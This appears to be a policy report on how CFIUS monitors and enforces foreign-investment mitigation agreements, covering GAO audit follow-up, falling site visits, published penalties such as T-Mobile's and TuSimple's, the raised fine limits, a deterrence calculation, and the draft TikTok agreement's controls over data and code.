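The agencies did not agree on who should write the compliance plans that the 2018 law calls for. Energy wrote a detailed plan for each agreement. Homeland Security wrote no separate plans because its officials thought the agreements and internal guidance were enough. Justice officials believed that Treasury kept the plans for the whole committee. CFIUS now reports that every active agreement that took effect in 2025 has a plan, but those are only a small part of the 234 agreements.

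### What Treasury has fixed since the audit

The audit ended with five recommendations to Treasury, which accepted all of them. The recommendations page kept by GAO lists three as implemented:

- In July 2024, Treasury reported that it had written down what its larger monitoring team is supposed to achieve, including a target caseload for each person.
- In February 2025, it reported that the agencies had agreed on written procedures for ending, waiving and amending agreements. The committee also agreed to review agreements for possible termination every two years.
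- In May 2025, it set a policy of holding two meetings a year at which the agencies discuss their staffing for this work. The meetings began in June.

The page lists the other two as open, with updates from April 2025. Treasury had drafted enforcement procedures and asked other members for comments, but the committee had not yet adopted the procedures. Treasury was also still analyzing whether its expanded staff was large enough.

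The committee may have finished the enforcement procedures since then. In August 2025, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to the Treasury Secretary, still listed timely responses to violations as a priority. In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported that Treasury had implemented four priority recommendations, and it no longer listed foreign investment among the areas needing attention. This is consistent with the committee having adopted the procedures, but the letter does not name the four recommendations.

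Treasury dealt with planning and paperwork fairly quickly but took longer with the procedure for punishing a breach. This isn't surprising, because agencies can agree to meet twice a year without giving anything up, while a fixed process for fines could limit each agency's ability to hold out for the result it wants.

### One visit in almost six years

Monitoring agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024. Spread across 234 agreements and conditions, the 2025 total averages one visit to each in almost six years, compared with about one every three years at the 2024 rate.

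Agencies prioritize their visits, so one company may get several a year while another gets none. Inspectors therefore see the companies of greatest concern more often than average, while other companies wait longer than six years for a visit.

Each visit is fairly thorough. CFIUS says the visits in 2025 included interviews, reviews of records, and checks of the controls on entry to buildings and networks.

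An agency would presumably put an AI lab near the top of its list, but three years between visits would still be a problem. In that time, a lab can replace its leading models several times, and probably much of the computing equipment that runs them, so a returning inspector might find little that the previous visit had covered.

### The February 2025 investment policy

The government wants fewer agreements that need long-term monitoring. President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 discourages open-ended agreements and calls for mitigation based on "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time", as quoted in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

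Colin Costello, a lawyer at Freshfields who used to represent the intelligence agencies on CFIUS, told MLex that one example would be a company selling a high-risk business unit, since there is nothing left to monitor after the sale. He also said officials want to revisit "zombie" agreements, very old ones whose risk has faded or that other rules now cover. Many agreements have a clause that allows changes when circumstances change, and Costello said the government wants companies to ask for those changes.

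There are good reasons for this approach. Companies complain that the agreements are costly to run and that some are out of date. *CFIUS and the "America First" Investment Policy*, a Stanford University paper, argues that regulators should cut red tape so that the US benefits fully from the investment its trading partners have promised. The audit also supports part of the case, since ending useless agreements would free staff to work on the others.

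But some risks continue indefinitely. A company can move its data to US servers by a certain date, but someone still has to check that the foreign owner doesn't get access to it later. One Homeland Security agreement had an expiry clause, but officials amended it and renewed some of the measures because the risks still concerned them. A one-time fix would be especially hard to find for an AI lab, because the sensitive asset is usually the models, and selling those off would leave the foreign investor with little reason to buy the company.

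The policy has had little visible effect on the number of agreements so far. CFIUS ended 23 agreements in 2025, two fewer than in 2024. Pillsbury suggests that the slight fall in the total number of agreements may reflect early efforts to apply the policy, but the total also fell in 2024, before the policy existed. The share of notices cleared with mitigation dropped from about 15 percent in 2023 to 8 percent in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025. Most of that drop came before the policy, and Dechert points out that the figures do not show that the policy caused any of it.

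### Why inspections fell

The fall from 79 visits to 40 may mean that the government has become less interested in enforcement. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, describes a "less strident enforcement posture" and cites the fall in visits and the lack of disclosed fines. The new policy also discourages long-term obligations, which is consistent with this interpretation.

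The other reading is that 2024 was the exception and 40 visits is a return to normal. MLex calculates a five-year average of 47 visits, or 39 without 2024. In 2023, Paul Rosen, then the Treasury official in charge of investment security, told companies to expect more compliance checks and site visits, and the 2024 figure suggests that he followed through. Costello expects the Trump administration to differ from its predecessor much less on punishing violations than on writing new agreements.

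A government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025 may have contributed, but it can't explain much. If the agencies had kept up the same pace through those six weeks, they would have made about 45 visits.

The second reading fits the numbers better, since one unusually busy year is a poor baseline. But it isn't very reassuring, because the normal level is roughly what the agencies managed in the years when officials told GAO they could not make as many visits as they thought necessary. In 2024, when Treasury made visits a priority and hired people, the agencies made far more, but still well short of one per agreement per year.

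### Breaches that nobody counts

The number of visits measures monitoring effort. CFIUS does not publish how often companies break the agreements, which one would need to know to judge whether the agreements work.

The government may not know how many violations occur across all agreements. Treasury officials told GAO that they had trouble tracking them because agencies kept records differently and violations are hard to count. A company might report one violation that an investigation finds to be several or none. Violations also range from a late report to the release of protected data, so a simple total would not mean much. At the time of the audit, Treasury was preparing a proposal to standardize the records and building a shared database.

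Officials said that most violations have been minor or technical, and that they typically happen early, while the company is still setting up its procedures. This may well be true, but agencies also pay the most attention to a company during that period, so they are more likely to notice an early violation than one in the seventh year.

Costello told MLex that most violations come to light because companies report themselves. Self-reporting is useful because a company often learns of a problem long before an inspector could, but it also means that the known cases come mainly from companies willing to admit to them. A company that deliberately breaks its agreement and says nothing would appear in the statistics as compliant unless an inspector, a monitor or an employee exposed it.

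Penalties are an even worse guide to how many breaches there are. CFIUS disclosed no penalties for 2025 and said that many instances of noncompliance do not lead to one. Wiley and A&O Shearman both conclude that officials found noncompliance during several of the 40 visits. The committee itself mentions noncompliance directly after the visits but does not say that the visits uncovered it. It issued two formal findings of noncompliance, but these were about companies that had failed to file a deal for review.

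Pillsbury warns that the lack of disclosed penalties does not mean there were none. In an earlier case, Treasury officials told the auditors in June 2023 that CFIUS had imposed penalties that year but had not yet announced them. The public learned only in July 2024 that CFIUS had imposed four in 2023, a record at the time (Export Compliance Daily, *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes*, 2024). Still, the law requires the annual report to describe any action to impose penalties, so their absence from the 2025 report is fairly good evidence that there were none, although Congress also receives a classified version.

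Even a definite zero would be hard to interpret. It could mean that companies behaved well, that officials settled problems by agreement, or that officials made fewer visits and found less. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the law makes information from the companies confidential, usually including the fact that they filed. Researchers therefore cannot compare companies under strict agreements with those under loose ones, or check later whether protected technology leaked.

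### The Senate's investigation of Team Telecom

An earlier investigation of a similar system shows how long weak monitoring can go unnoticed. Team Telecom, an informal group of officials from the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense, advised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on license applications from foreign-owned telephone and internet carriers. The group could ask a carrier to sign a security agreement before the FCC granted a license, and was then supposed to monitor compliance, much as CFIUS agencies do.

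In 2020, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined US oversight of telecommunications carriers owned by the Chinese government. The two senators who led the investigation concluded that the US government had provided "little-to-no oversight" of these carriers for nearly twenty years, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. They also found that China had targeted the US telecommunications industry for espionage.

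The following year, the FCC revoked the authorization of China Telecom Americas, a carrier ultimately controlled by the Chinese government. It was the first time the FCC had revoked a carrier's authorization on national security grounds. The revocation shows that the government had a much stronger penalty available than any it had used before, though the timing alone does not prove that the Senate's investigation caused the decision.

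Team Telecom is an imperfect comparison because CFIUS, unlike that informal group, has a legal duty to monitor its agreements. CFIUS also has far more staff than it did a decade ago. But the FCC could threaten to revoke a carrier's authorization long after the original approval, because the carrier needed it to keep operating. That advantage over CFIUS would be missing in the oversight of AI labs, which do not need a comparable federal license to operate in the United States.

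## Recorded breaches and what failed in each

CFIUS's short published descriptions of its penalties are the best public record of how mitigation agreements fail. In July 2026 its enforcement page listed nine penalties, the latest from 2024. Eight were for breaking mitigation conditions, and one was for false statements in a filing, before any agreement existed.

| Year | Breach | Failed safeguard | Harm found | Penalty |
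|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Company lacked required security policies and sent inadequate reports | Internal policies and reporting | None stated | $1 million |
| 2019 | Company did not restrict or adequately monitor access to protected data | Access controls under an interim order | None stated | $750,000 |
| 2023 | Foreign owner missed the deadline to sell its stake | Divestment deadline | Prolonged risk | $100,000 |
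| 2023 | Foreign owner missed the deadline to sell its stake | Divestment deadline | Prolonged risk | $200,000 |
| 2023 | Company twice failed to keep a notice of its foreign ownership on its website | Warning to customers | Possible risk to customers' data and technology | $990,000 |
| 2024 | Filing contained five material misstatements, including forged documents | Honest information during review | Weaker assessment of the risk | $1.25 million |
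| 2024 | Majority shareholders removed all independent directors | Security director and the board's security committee | Increased risk | $8.5 million |
| 2024 | Parties did not move sensitive assets to a protected subsidiary | Separation of assets from the foreign owner | Increased risk | $18 million and divestment |
| 2024 | T-Mobile did not prevent unauthorized data access and reported some incidents late | Access controls and incident reporting | Actual harm to national security | $60 million |

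The nine penalties total about $91 million, and T-Mobile accounts for two-thirds of that. The median penalty is $1 million. T-Mobile is the only case in which CFIUS says a breach harmed national security. In the others, it describes a risk or doesn't mention harm.

Seven of the nine penalties date from 2023 and 2024. CFIUS issued only two from its creation in 1975 through 2022, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. The increase probably reflects a change in enforcement more than in company behavior. Treasury published its penalty guidelines in October 2022 and hired more staff, and some of the conduct CFIUS then punished was several years old. *CFIUS Enforcement* dates three penalties to 2023, although CFIUS reported four for that year. The fourth was probably T-Mobile's, since CFIUS sent the company an initial notice of penalty in 2023 and closed the case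 in 2024.

Many of the breaches came early in an agreement, which is when officials told GAO that violations tend to happen. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the 2018 penalty concerned an agreement from 2016, and the 2019 penalty concerned an order from 2018. The $18 million breach happened on the day the deal closed.

### T-Mobile's unauthorized data access

T-Mobile US, which has a German parent, signed a national security agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint, a rival mobile carrier. The merger closed in April 2020. CFIUS determined that T-Mobile did too little to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data from August 2020 to June 2021. The company also failed to report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit any damage.

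The late reporting is arguably the more worrying failure. Any large company will have some unauthorized access, and a monitoring agency that hears of it quickly can help contain it. But the agencies learn of most violations from the companies themselves, so when a company reports late, the government loses its main way of finding out in time.

CFIUS has not disclosed what the data was, who obtained it or how. Weil's *CFIUS Locked and Loaded* (2024), a law firm's analysis, adds that the committee disclosed no aggravating or mitigating factors, though it had done so for the three penalties of 2023. Outsiders therefore can't tell why the fine was $60 million, and another company could not use the case to estimate the fine for a similar lapse. CFIUS says that T-Mobile has since worked with it to improve compliance.

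Ankura, a consulting firm that audits and monitors companies under these agreements, says one common cause of breaches is that a company interprets a term more narrowly than the agencies do. Ankura sells the services it recommends, but it also has direct experience with more agreements than almost anyone outside government. The agreements often define terms such as "access" and "sensitive data" broadly on purpose, so that they still apply when the business changes. As a result, a company can break the agreement while believing that it complies. Ankura recommends writing down a working definition of each term and showing it to the agencies, although they may still disagree later even if they don't object at first.

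Ankura also finds that companies often don't know where all their sensitive data is. Someone may have copied it to a collaboration site or an outside supplier's software, where the access controls don't apply. Mapping the copies is slow and expensive in a large company, particularly one with decentralized management. This isn't evidence about T-Mobile specifically, but a company that had just merged two national networks would have had an unusually hard time keeping track of its data.

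T-Mobile's violations ended in June 2021, and the penalty became public in August 2024. According to Ropes & Gray, CFIUS had never before named a company it penalized. The committee says it may disclose more when a company has already made its agreement public, as T-Mobile had.

### TuSimple's shareholders remove the independent directors

CFIUS does not name the company that received the $8.5 million penalty, but TuSimple's disclosures match the description closely. TuSimple, a San Diego company that developed self-driving trucks, announced a settlement with CFIUS over temporary vacancies in its security positions in 2022 and questions about whether it had transferred certain intellectual property. The company admitted no fault, according to the announcement in Self Drive News' *TuSimple Reaches Agreement on CFIUS Investigation*. FreightWaves' *TuSimple plans to settle federal fraud lawsuit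 for $189M* dates the settlement to May 2024.

The settlement amount is less certain. TechCrunch's *TuSimple sent sensitive self-driving data to China after US national security agreement*, which relies on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, puts it at $6 million, as does Senator Josh Hawley's letter to the attorney general, *Hawley Letter to AG Bondi on Export Violations* (Hawley, 2025). CFIUS puts it at $8.5 million. Nobody has publicly explained the difference, but the facts in the two accounts are so similar that they almost certainly describe the same case.

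Sun Dream, an affiliate of the Chinese internet company Sina, held 20 percent of TuSimple when TuSimple went public in April 2021. CFIUS investigated the investment, and in February 2022 TuSimple signed a national security agreement. According to FreightWaves' *US takes limited oversight of TuSimple as foreign investment probe ends*, Sun Dream agreed not to buy more shares, and its two directors agreed to leave the board. TuSimple also had to appoint a security officer and a security director, who would set up a government security committee on the board. The company's chief legal officer told Bloomberg News that the measures would keep some information, including source code and algorithms, from its China division.

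As written, the safeguards were fairly complete. According to Bottini & Bottini's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), a court filing by lawyers for two shareholders who later sued, the company could not share protected information until the security committee had reviewed and approved it.

TuSimple's safeguards failed first when the company bypassed its security committee, and again when its controlling shareholders removed the committee's members. In October 2022 TuSimple disclosed that it had shared confidential information that year with Hydron, a truck company founded by TuSimple's co-founder Mo Chen, without telling the committee and before the two companies had signed a nondisclosure agreement. TuSimple said it didn't know whether Hydron had passed the information on. The board dismissed the other co-founder, Xiaodi Hou, as chief executive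 at the end of October.

On November 10, holders of a majority of the votes removed four directors by written consent, which did not require a meeting, according to a TuSimple securities filing. The lawsuit alleges that Chen and Hou had combined their shares, which carried 59 percent of the votes. Hou was the only director who stayed. One of the four removed, Reed Werner, had joined the board when the company reached its agreement with the government, according to SupplyChainBrain.

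With the independent directors gone, TuSimple had no security director, and its security committee had no members who could do its work. CFIUS concluded that the company had breached the agreement by failing to ensure that someone could carry out these duties. According to TuSimple (2023), three independent directors sat on the committee by January 17, 2023, two of them appointed after CFIUS said it did not object. The gap therefore lasted at most about ten weeks.

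Ordinary company law let the majority shareholders dismiss the people who were supposed to restrain the company, which was the agreement's weak point. The threat to the safeguards came from Chen and Hou, who were founders, rather than from the foreign investor that had prompted the review, which had already given up its board seats. A clause in BETA's agreement is meant to prevent this by delaying a director's removal until the government approves a successor. CFIUS has not published TuSimple's agreement, so it isn't clear whether the agreement lacked such a clause or the shareholders ignored one.

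TuSimple may also have done some of the damage without breaching its agreement. TechCrunch reports that the company kept sharing data with partners in China until its deadline to comply, about six months after signing, and that CFIUS found this did not technically violate the agreement. The account is second-hand, but if it is right, the agreement left the technology exposed during the months when the company had the most reason to transfer it.

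### A court order that shareholders won

In December 2023 TuSimple said it was closing its US operations and shifting its focus to Asia. Two shareholders, Norman and Judith Wilhoite, sued its founders and Hydron later that month, alleging that they had misappropriated the company's trade secrets. The Wilhoites asked a federal court to stop any further transfers.

The judge granted the request within three weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) barred the defendants for 45 days from violating the national security agreement or sending trade secrets to Hydron or abroad. TuSimple argued that the shareholders had no evidence of misappropriation. The judge answered that an emergency order did not require direct proof, and he relied on circumstantial evidence, such as Hydron's announcement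 that its trucks were ready for autonomous driving only 20 months after its founding, when TuSimple had spent over seven years on its technology.

The court later modified the order, and the parties settled before any judge ruled on whether the defendants had done anything wrong. Still, the case shows that a court can act on an agreement like this in weeks. Shareholders obtained the order using trade-secret law, about four months before the CFIUS settlement. They could sue because TuSimple had public shareholders and had disclosed both its agreement and its dealings with Hydron. Shareholders in a private company with a confidential agreement would have had much less basis for a suit.

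### Assets that never reached the protected subsidiary

In the $18 million case, a foreign company bought certain assets of a US business. The national security agreement required the most sensitive assets to go into a protected subsidiary, out of the buyer's reach. The parties failed to ensure that this happened when the deal closed. CFIUS does not name the parties or describe the assets.

This breach undermined the agreement from the start, because a good security officer and well-designed networks are of little use to a protected subsidiary if the assets are somewhere else. It should also have been one of the easier failures to prevent. The parties could have listed the assets in advance and had an outside auditor confirm the transfer before the buyer took over. CFIUS doesn't explain how the problem came to light or how long it lasted.

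The outcome was the most severe on the list apart from T-Mobile's fine. The agreement was meant to make the foreign ownership safe. After it failed, the government settled for ending that ownership, and the foreign buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary that holds the assets. CFIUS can waive parts of the $18 million fine if the parties complete the sale and other remedial work, which gives them a financial reason to fix the problem.

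### The missed divestment deadlines of 2023

Two of the 2023 penalties concern foreign owners that had agreed to sell their stakes in US businesses by a fixed date and didn't. CFIUS fined one party $200,000 and the other $100,000. Both repeatedly violated other terms of their agreements, went a long time without seriously trying to sell, and did not warn CFIUS in time that they would miss the deadline.

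The committee reduced the penalties partly because the COVID pandemic had made it harder to find buyers. In the $100,000 case it also considered the party's small size and lack of sophistication. These are reasonable grounds for leniency, but the foreign owners kept the stakes that CFIUS wanted them to sell, and their penalties for the delay were smaller than many companies' legal fees for a single deal.

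These cases are also a warning about the current preference for conditions that a company can complete by a certain date. Even a sale, which is about as clear and checkable as a condition can be, needs someone to follow up and a penalty large enough that missing the date costs more than selling at a bad price.

The company that failed to keep a notice on its website paid $990,000, five times the fine for an unsold stake. Its promise to keep the notice up was in a letter of assurance, a less formal type of mitigation agreement. CFIUS cited the length of the violations, the involvement of managers, the lack of compliance procedures and training, and the company's failure to report itself. Risk alone doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two fines, so the size of a CFIUS fine evidently depends a good deal on how the company behaved.

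### Letters that record a breach without a fine

Many violations never lead to a penalty. The monitoring agencies can instead send a Determination of Noncompliance Transmittal letter, which tells a company that it committed a violation. They do this when they have decided not to pursue further remedies or need more information before deciding on a penalty.

They generally use the letters for first-time, inadvertent and limited violations that did no harm and had little potential to do any. They are more likely to use one if the company reported the violation itself and fixed it quickly. The letter stays on the company's record, and CFIUS may treat it as an aggravating factor if the company commits another violation.

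CFIUS gives four examples of violations that led to a letter:

- A company did not file a mandatory declaration on time.
- A company did not keep certain protected information on a separate network, as its letter of assurance required.
- A party transferred assets to a company under the control of certain foreign persons, in violation of a CFIUS order.
- A company did not prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property.

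The last two don't sound minor. An unauthorized transfer to foreign owners is close to what most agreements exist to prevent, and the fourth example resembles what cost T-Mobile $60 million. The circumstances may have been very different, but CFIUS doesn't describe them.

CFIUS does not publish the letters. It had not provided statistics on them either, according to *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments*, a 2024 summary by the law firm White & Case. Each letter records a breach that the government has confirmed, but the ratio of letters to fines is unknown.

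### Which breaches reach the public list

A breach appears on the enforcement page only if somebody notices it, CFIUS's members all agree on a penalty, and the committee is willing to publish the result. The nine cases are therefore a poor sample of all breaches, and they show that a safeguard can fail but not how often it does.

The list probably overrepresents breaches that are easy to see. Of the eight penalties for breaking mitigation conditions, at least five involved a breach that officials could have noticed without inspecting the company. Two parties missed a deadline in their agreements, and another company left a notice off its public website. TuSimple disclosed the removal of its directors in a securities filing. The company in the 2018 case sent the agencies inadequate reports.

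Quiet copying of data is much harder to notice, and only the 2019 case and T-Mobile's clearly involve access to data. Such breaches may be rare, but the record would look the same if an employee of a foreign parent had copied a US company's source code and nobody had checked the access logs. The worst security breach at an AI lab would be the copying of its model weights, and the recorded cases provide the least evidence about that kind of breach.

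Confidentiality makes the sample less representative. Alvarez & Marsal (2025), a consulting firm, notes that the committee rarely identifies companies under its agreements. T-Mobile is the only company named on the page. TuSimple is identifiable because it had public shareholders, who sued. There is more to learn from these two cases than from the others partly because the companies are known. A privately held company could have failed in a more instructive way without anyone outside government knowing.

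### Sanctions other than fines

Besides fining a company, CFIUS can in certain circumstances:

- revoke the deal's safe harbor and reopen the review, which may lead to new conditions
- negotiate a plan to fix the problem, with penalties if the company breaks the plan
- require the company to file its future covered deals for up to five years
- ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it

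Alvarez & Marsal wrote in February 2025 that CFIUS had so far enforced only through fines. The divestment in the $18 million case is a partial exception because the parties agreed to it. Reopening a review may be the most powerful option because it could end in an order to sell the company, but the law makes it a last resort.

In February 2026, the Department of Justice sued the Chinese company Suirui for not selling Jupiter Systems as the President had ordered. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) follows the case, which concerns a presidential order rather than a mitigation agreement. The July 2025 order gave Suirui 120 days to sell. According to the department's complaint, CFIUS extended the deadline twice at the companies' request.

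On May 26 the court put Jupiter under a receiver, an outside manager who runs a company under the court's direction. Suirui had argued that the government could not show urgent harm, since the deal had closed years earlier and nobody had shown that Suirui had done anything to damage national security. It also argued that CFIUS had withheld evidence. The court allowed that defense to be raised but found that CFIUS had disclosed enough. It decided that only a receiver would deal with the risk while the case continued.

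A receiver is a far stronger remedy than a fine because it removes the owner's control of the company. But the government didn't get one until three and a half months after it sued, and more than ten months after the President's order. That may be soon enough to protect a supplier of video equipment from slow interference, but it would be too late to stop an owner who wanted to copy a file.

### Penalty limits before and after November 2024

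Treasury published a rule on November 26, 2024 that raised the maximum fines (Covington, *Treasury Department Publishes Final Rule to Enhance CFIUS's Enforcement Authorities*, 2024). It took effect a month later. The limits below are per violation and come from Sullivan & Cromwell (2024), Crowell & Moring's *CFIUS Finalizes Regulations to Increase Penalties* and ACI, a conference organizer.

| Violation | Earlier maximum | Maximum from December 26, 2024 |
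|---|---|---|
| False certification, or a material misstatement or omission | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Failure to file a mandatory declaration | $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever is greater | $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater |
| Breach of a material term of a mitigation agreement | $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever is greater | The greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal, and the value of the violator's interest in the business |

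The change is largest for dishonest filings. In the forgery case, CFIUS imposed the maximum of $250,000 for each of five misstatements, for a total of $1.25 million. White & Case calculates that the same case could bring a $25 million penalty under the new maximum. Davis Polk's *Treasury finalizes rule expanding CFIUS monitoring and enforcement authority* notes that the new maximum applies to new misstatements even when the deal closed before the rule took effect.

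The maximum fine for breaching a mitigation agreement is now at least $5 million, which matters mainly in small deals because CFIUS could already fine a company up to the value of the transaction. The more interesting change lets CFIUS fine a violator up to the value of its interest, measured at the time of the deal or of the violation. If a foreign fund paid $20 million for part of an AI lab and the stake was worth $2 billion when the fund broke its agreement, the limit for each violation would rise from $20 million under the old rules to $2 billion under the new ones.

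Under the rule, CFIUS can also now request the information it needs to monitor or enforce an agreement, and to find out whether a company misled it in a review that has already ended (Dechert, *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, 2026). This may help enforcement as much as the higher limits do, since CFIUS has to prove a violation before it can fine anyone.

### When a fine is large enough to deter

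Suppose that a company would gain an amount G from breaking its agreement, and that the fine would be F. If p is the probability that the government detects the breach and penalizes it, the expected fine is p times F. The fine deters a company that cares only about money if

pF > G

Nobody outside the government can calculate p, because nobody knows how many breaches there are. In 2023 and 2024, CFIUS imposed six penalties for breaking mitigation conditions, or three a year, when about 244 agreements and conditions were active. If we assume for illustration that one in ten of these had a serious breach each year, there would be about 24 breaches a year, and p would be roughly one in eight. With fewer breaches p would be higher, and in a year without penalties, such as 2025, it would be zero.

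If the chance of detection is one in eight, even a fine as large as T-Mobile's $60 million has an expected cost of only $7.5 million. If a company stood to gain $100 million from a breach, that fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. With a one-in-eight chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $800 million to deter it.

T-Mobile's deal for Sprint was worth about $23 billion, so the $60 million fine was about 0.26 percent of its value. Even an $800 million fine, about 3.5 percent, would have been far below the limit that applied before the new rule. Raising the limits therefore does little for large deals unless the committee also becomes willing to impose much larger fines or gets better at detecting breaches.

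Treasury has imposed a larger fine, relative to the size of the investment, under a separate program that covers American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. In October 2026 it announced the program's first penalty. It fined Amidi, a US company, $200,000 for not reporting that a fund it controlled had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Chinese robotics and AI company, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026), a law firm analysis, dates the penalty to July. The fine was more than twice the investment, so if breaking the rule had been worth as much as the whole investment, about a 46 percent chance of being fined would have been enough to deter it. But a high ratio is easier to reach when the investment is this small, and $200,000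 is not much money for a large investor.

The condition leaves out other costs of a breach. TuSimple agreed to pay $189 million to settle a class action by investors. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Final Judgment and Order of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) records that the defendants in the trade-secret case and a related one in Delaware settled for $42.5 million, which went to the company. Together the settlements were about 27 times the CFIUS fine. They were not penalties for breaking the agreement, and the larger suit was at least partly about the safety of the trucks, but a company that expects lawsuits like these has reasons beyond the fine to avoid a breach.

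It also assumes that companies break agreements on purpose. There is no sign that T-Mobile gained anything from the unauthorized access to its data. In a case of carelessness, G is better understood as the money a company saves by not building good controls. Fines can still help by making neglect more expensive, but they work through the company's security budget, so their effect depends on how well managers understand their own systems.

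A more serious problem is that the person who gains from a breach may not be the one who pays for it. TuSimple's majority shareholders removed the directors, but CFIUS penalized the company, so the cost fell on all its shareholders, including those who objected. If a founder expects to keep most of the gain and bear only part of the fine, a penalty that looks large enough to deter the company can be too small to deter the founder. One possible remedy is to have founders sign the agreement in their own names, as Momentus's Russian co-founders did.

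The government also has to be able to collect the money it is owed. By the time TuSimple settled with CFIUS, it had announced the closure of its US business, and the shareholders who sued feared that the proceeds would leave the country. TuSimple did pay, but a company has much less reason to pay once it has moved its staff, money and technology abroad.

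## TikTok: an agreement written for an algorithm

None of the nine published penalties concerns a foreign owner that secretly altered its company's software. But the government's two main worries about TikTok were that its Chinese parent, ByteDance, might let the Chinese government have Americans' data and that it might secretly change which videos Americans saw. In 2021 and 2022, TikTok negotiated a national security agreement meant to prevent both. CFIUS never signed it, but a lawsuit made the draft public, so outsiders can see how the two sides tried to write a mitigation agreement for an algorithm.

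The algorithm is TikTok's recommendation engine. It picks a pool of candidate videos for each user, then uses machine-learning models to score and rank them by their likely appeal. Staff can also promote particular videos or hold them back. The app had about 170 million monthly users in the United States in 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), a federal appeals court ruling on the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban.

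### How the draft came about

ByteDance relaunched TikTok in the United States in 2018 after acquiring Musical.ly, another video app. CFIUS began asking about the acquisition in 2019, after it had closed. In August 2020 the committee concluded that TikTok could not adequately reduce the risk, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to divest the assets behind the US app. TikTok sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case at both sides' request while they looked for an alternative.

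TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations over the next two years. Officials also had long technical discussions with Oracle, the US cloud company that would store the data and review the code. TikTok sent its last proposal in August 2022. Its lawyers say CFIUS then "ceased any substantive negotiations", the Dayton Daily News reported.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*, the record of the later court case, includes a redacted copy of the agreement dated August 23, 2022. The copy is labeled as the parties' draft, so it shows terms that TikTok was prepared to accept, but the government may never have agreed to some of them. TikTok had a strong reason to accept a lot, because signing would have resolved the 2020 order to divest.

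### A subsidiary that ByteDance would own but not run

The draft agreement centered on a separate US company, TikTok U.S. Data Security, which was supposed to operate independently of ByteDance even though ByteDance would still own it through a chain of subsidiaries. The draft dealt with this ownership partly through its definition of "CFIUS Restricted Persons", a category that covered the governments of countries such as China, companies based there, and anything those companies owned. The US subsidiary would presumably have belonged in that category because of its parent, so the draft excluded it.

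To support the subsidiary's independence, the draft also required government approval of its key managers, including the chief executive, the general counsel, the heads of security and every officer who reported directly to the board. The monitoring agencies could add other employees to this group at their sole discretion.

Forbes obtained a draft of the agreement from the summer of 2022, which may differ from the version in the court record. Under it, a security committee would make certain decisions without the involvement or knowledge of ByteDance's leaders. The committee's members would be responsible first for US national security and second for making money, according to ETCentric's *Plans for TikTok Containment Would Give Feds Broad Power*. According to Reason's *U.S. Emulates Communist China in New TikTok Draft Agreement*, the same draft would let agencies inspect TikTok's US facilities,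 records and servers with little or no notice, veto the hiring of the subsidiary's leaders, and block changes to the app's US terms of service, privacy policy and moderation policies.

Ama Adams, a lawyer who handles CFIUS cases, told Forbes that inspection rights and a third-party monitor were fairly typical, but that she had never seen language go so far in creating a structure with allegiance to the United States (republished by her firm, Ropes & Gray, 2023). The Pentagon, however, imposes a similar duty on the outside directors of defense contractors. The veto over moderation policies seems more unusual, since it would have given officials influence over what people could say on a social network.

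### Data that ByteDance could still receive

The draft sorted information about US users into three categories.

| Category | What it covered | Could ByteDance receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data | Usernames, passwords, content users had created, and other identifying information | Only under limited-access rules |
| Excepted data | Data that creators chose to share, engineering and business metrics, purchase data, and scrambled identifiers for routing users to the US platform | Yes |
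| Public data | Anything users made public or that users of the app could generally see | Yes |

The draft defined "access" so broadly that an engineer who only viewed protected data on a screen would have counted as having access to it. It also limited some exceptions. For example, TikTok had to warn shoppers that their purchase data might go abroad, and after a year only the US subsidiary could keep that data, unless an approved function still required it.

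These exceptions are practical, since an app that works across borders has to recognize which users are American, and a seller abroad has to know where to send a package. But the exceptions meant that some data about Americans would keep flowing to ByteDance even if everyone complied perfectly, which became one of the government's main objections.

### Oracle's review and the power to suspend TikTok

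Oracle would host the US platform and inspect its source code, including that of the recommendation engine. It would have 180 days to complete its initial review. ByteDance would set up secure centers in approved countries where Oracle, the US subsidiary and other outside reviewers could examine the code. The draft also provided for a third-party monitor, and in the Forbes version the agencies could order audits at the companies' expense.

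The draft's definitions show how much a reviewer would need besides the code. They cover diagrams of the whole system, of who controls each part, and of where data enters, leaves and is stored. They also distinguish source code, which programmers write, from executable code, which machines run. This distinction matters because a reviewer who approves the source code learns very little about the app on people's phones if that app was built from different code.

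If TikTok deployed unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data, the government could order it to suspend the US platform. TikTok called this a "kill switch" and considered it a stronger remedy than any in earlier CFIUS agreements. A suspension would have been faster than a fine like T-Mobile's.

The government objected that it could use this power only in the listed circumstances. Officials could not order TikTok to shut down if it had broken neither rule, even if US intelligence agencies concluded that it had become dangerous.

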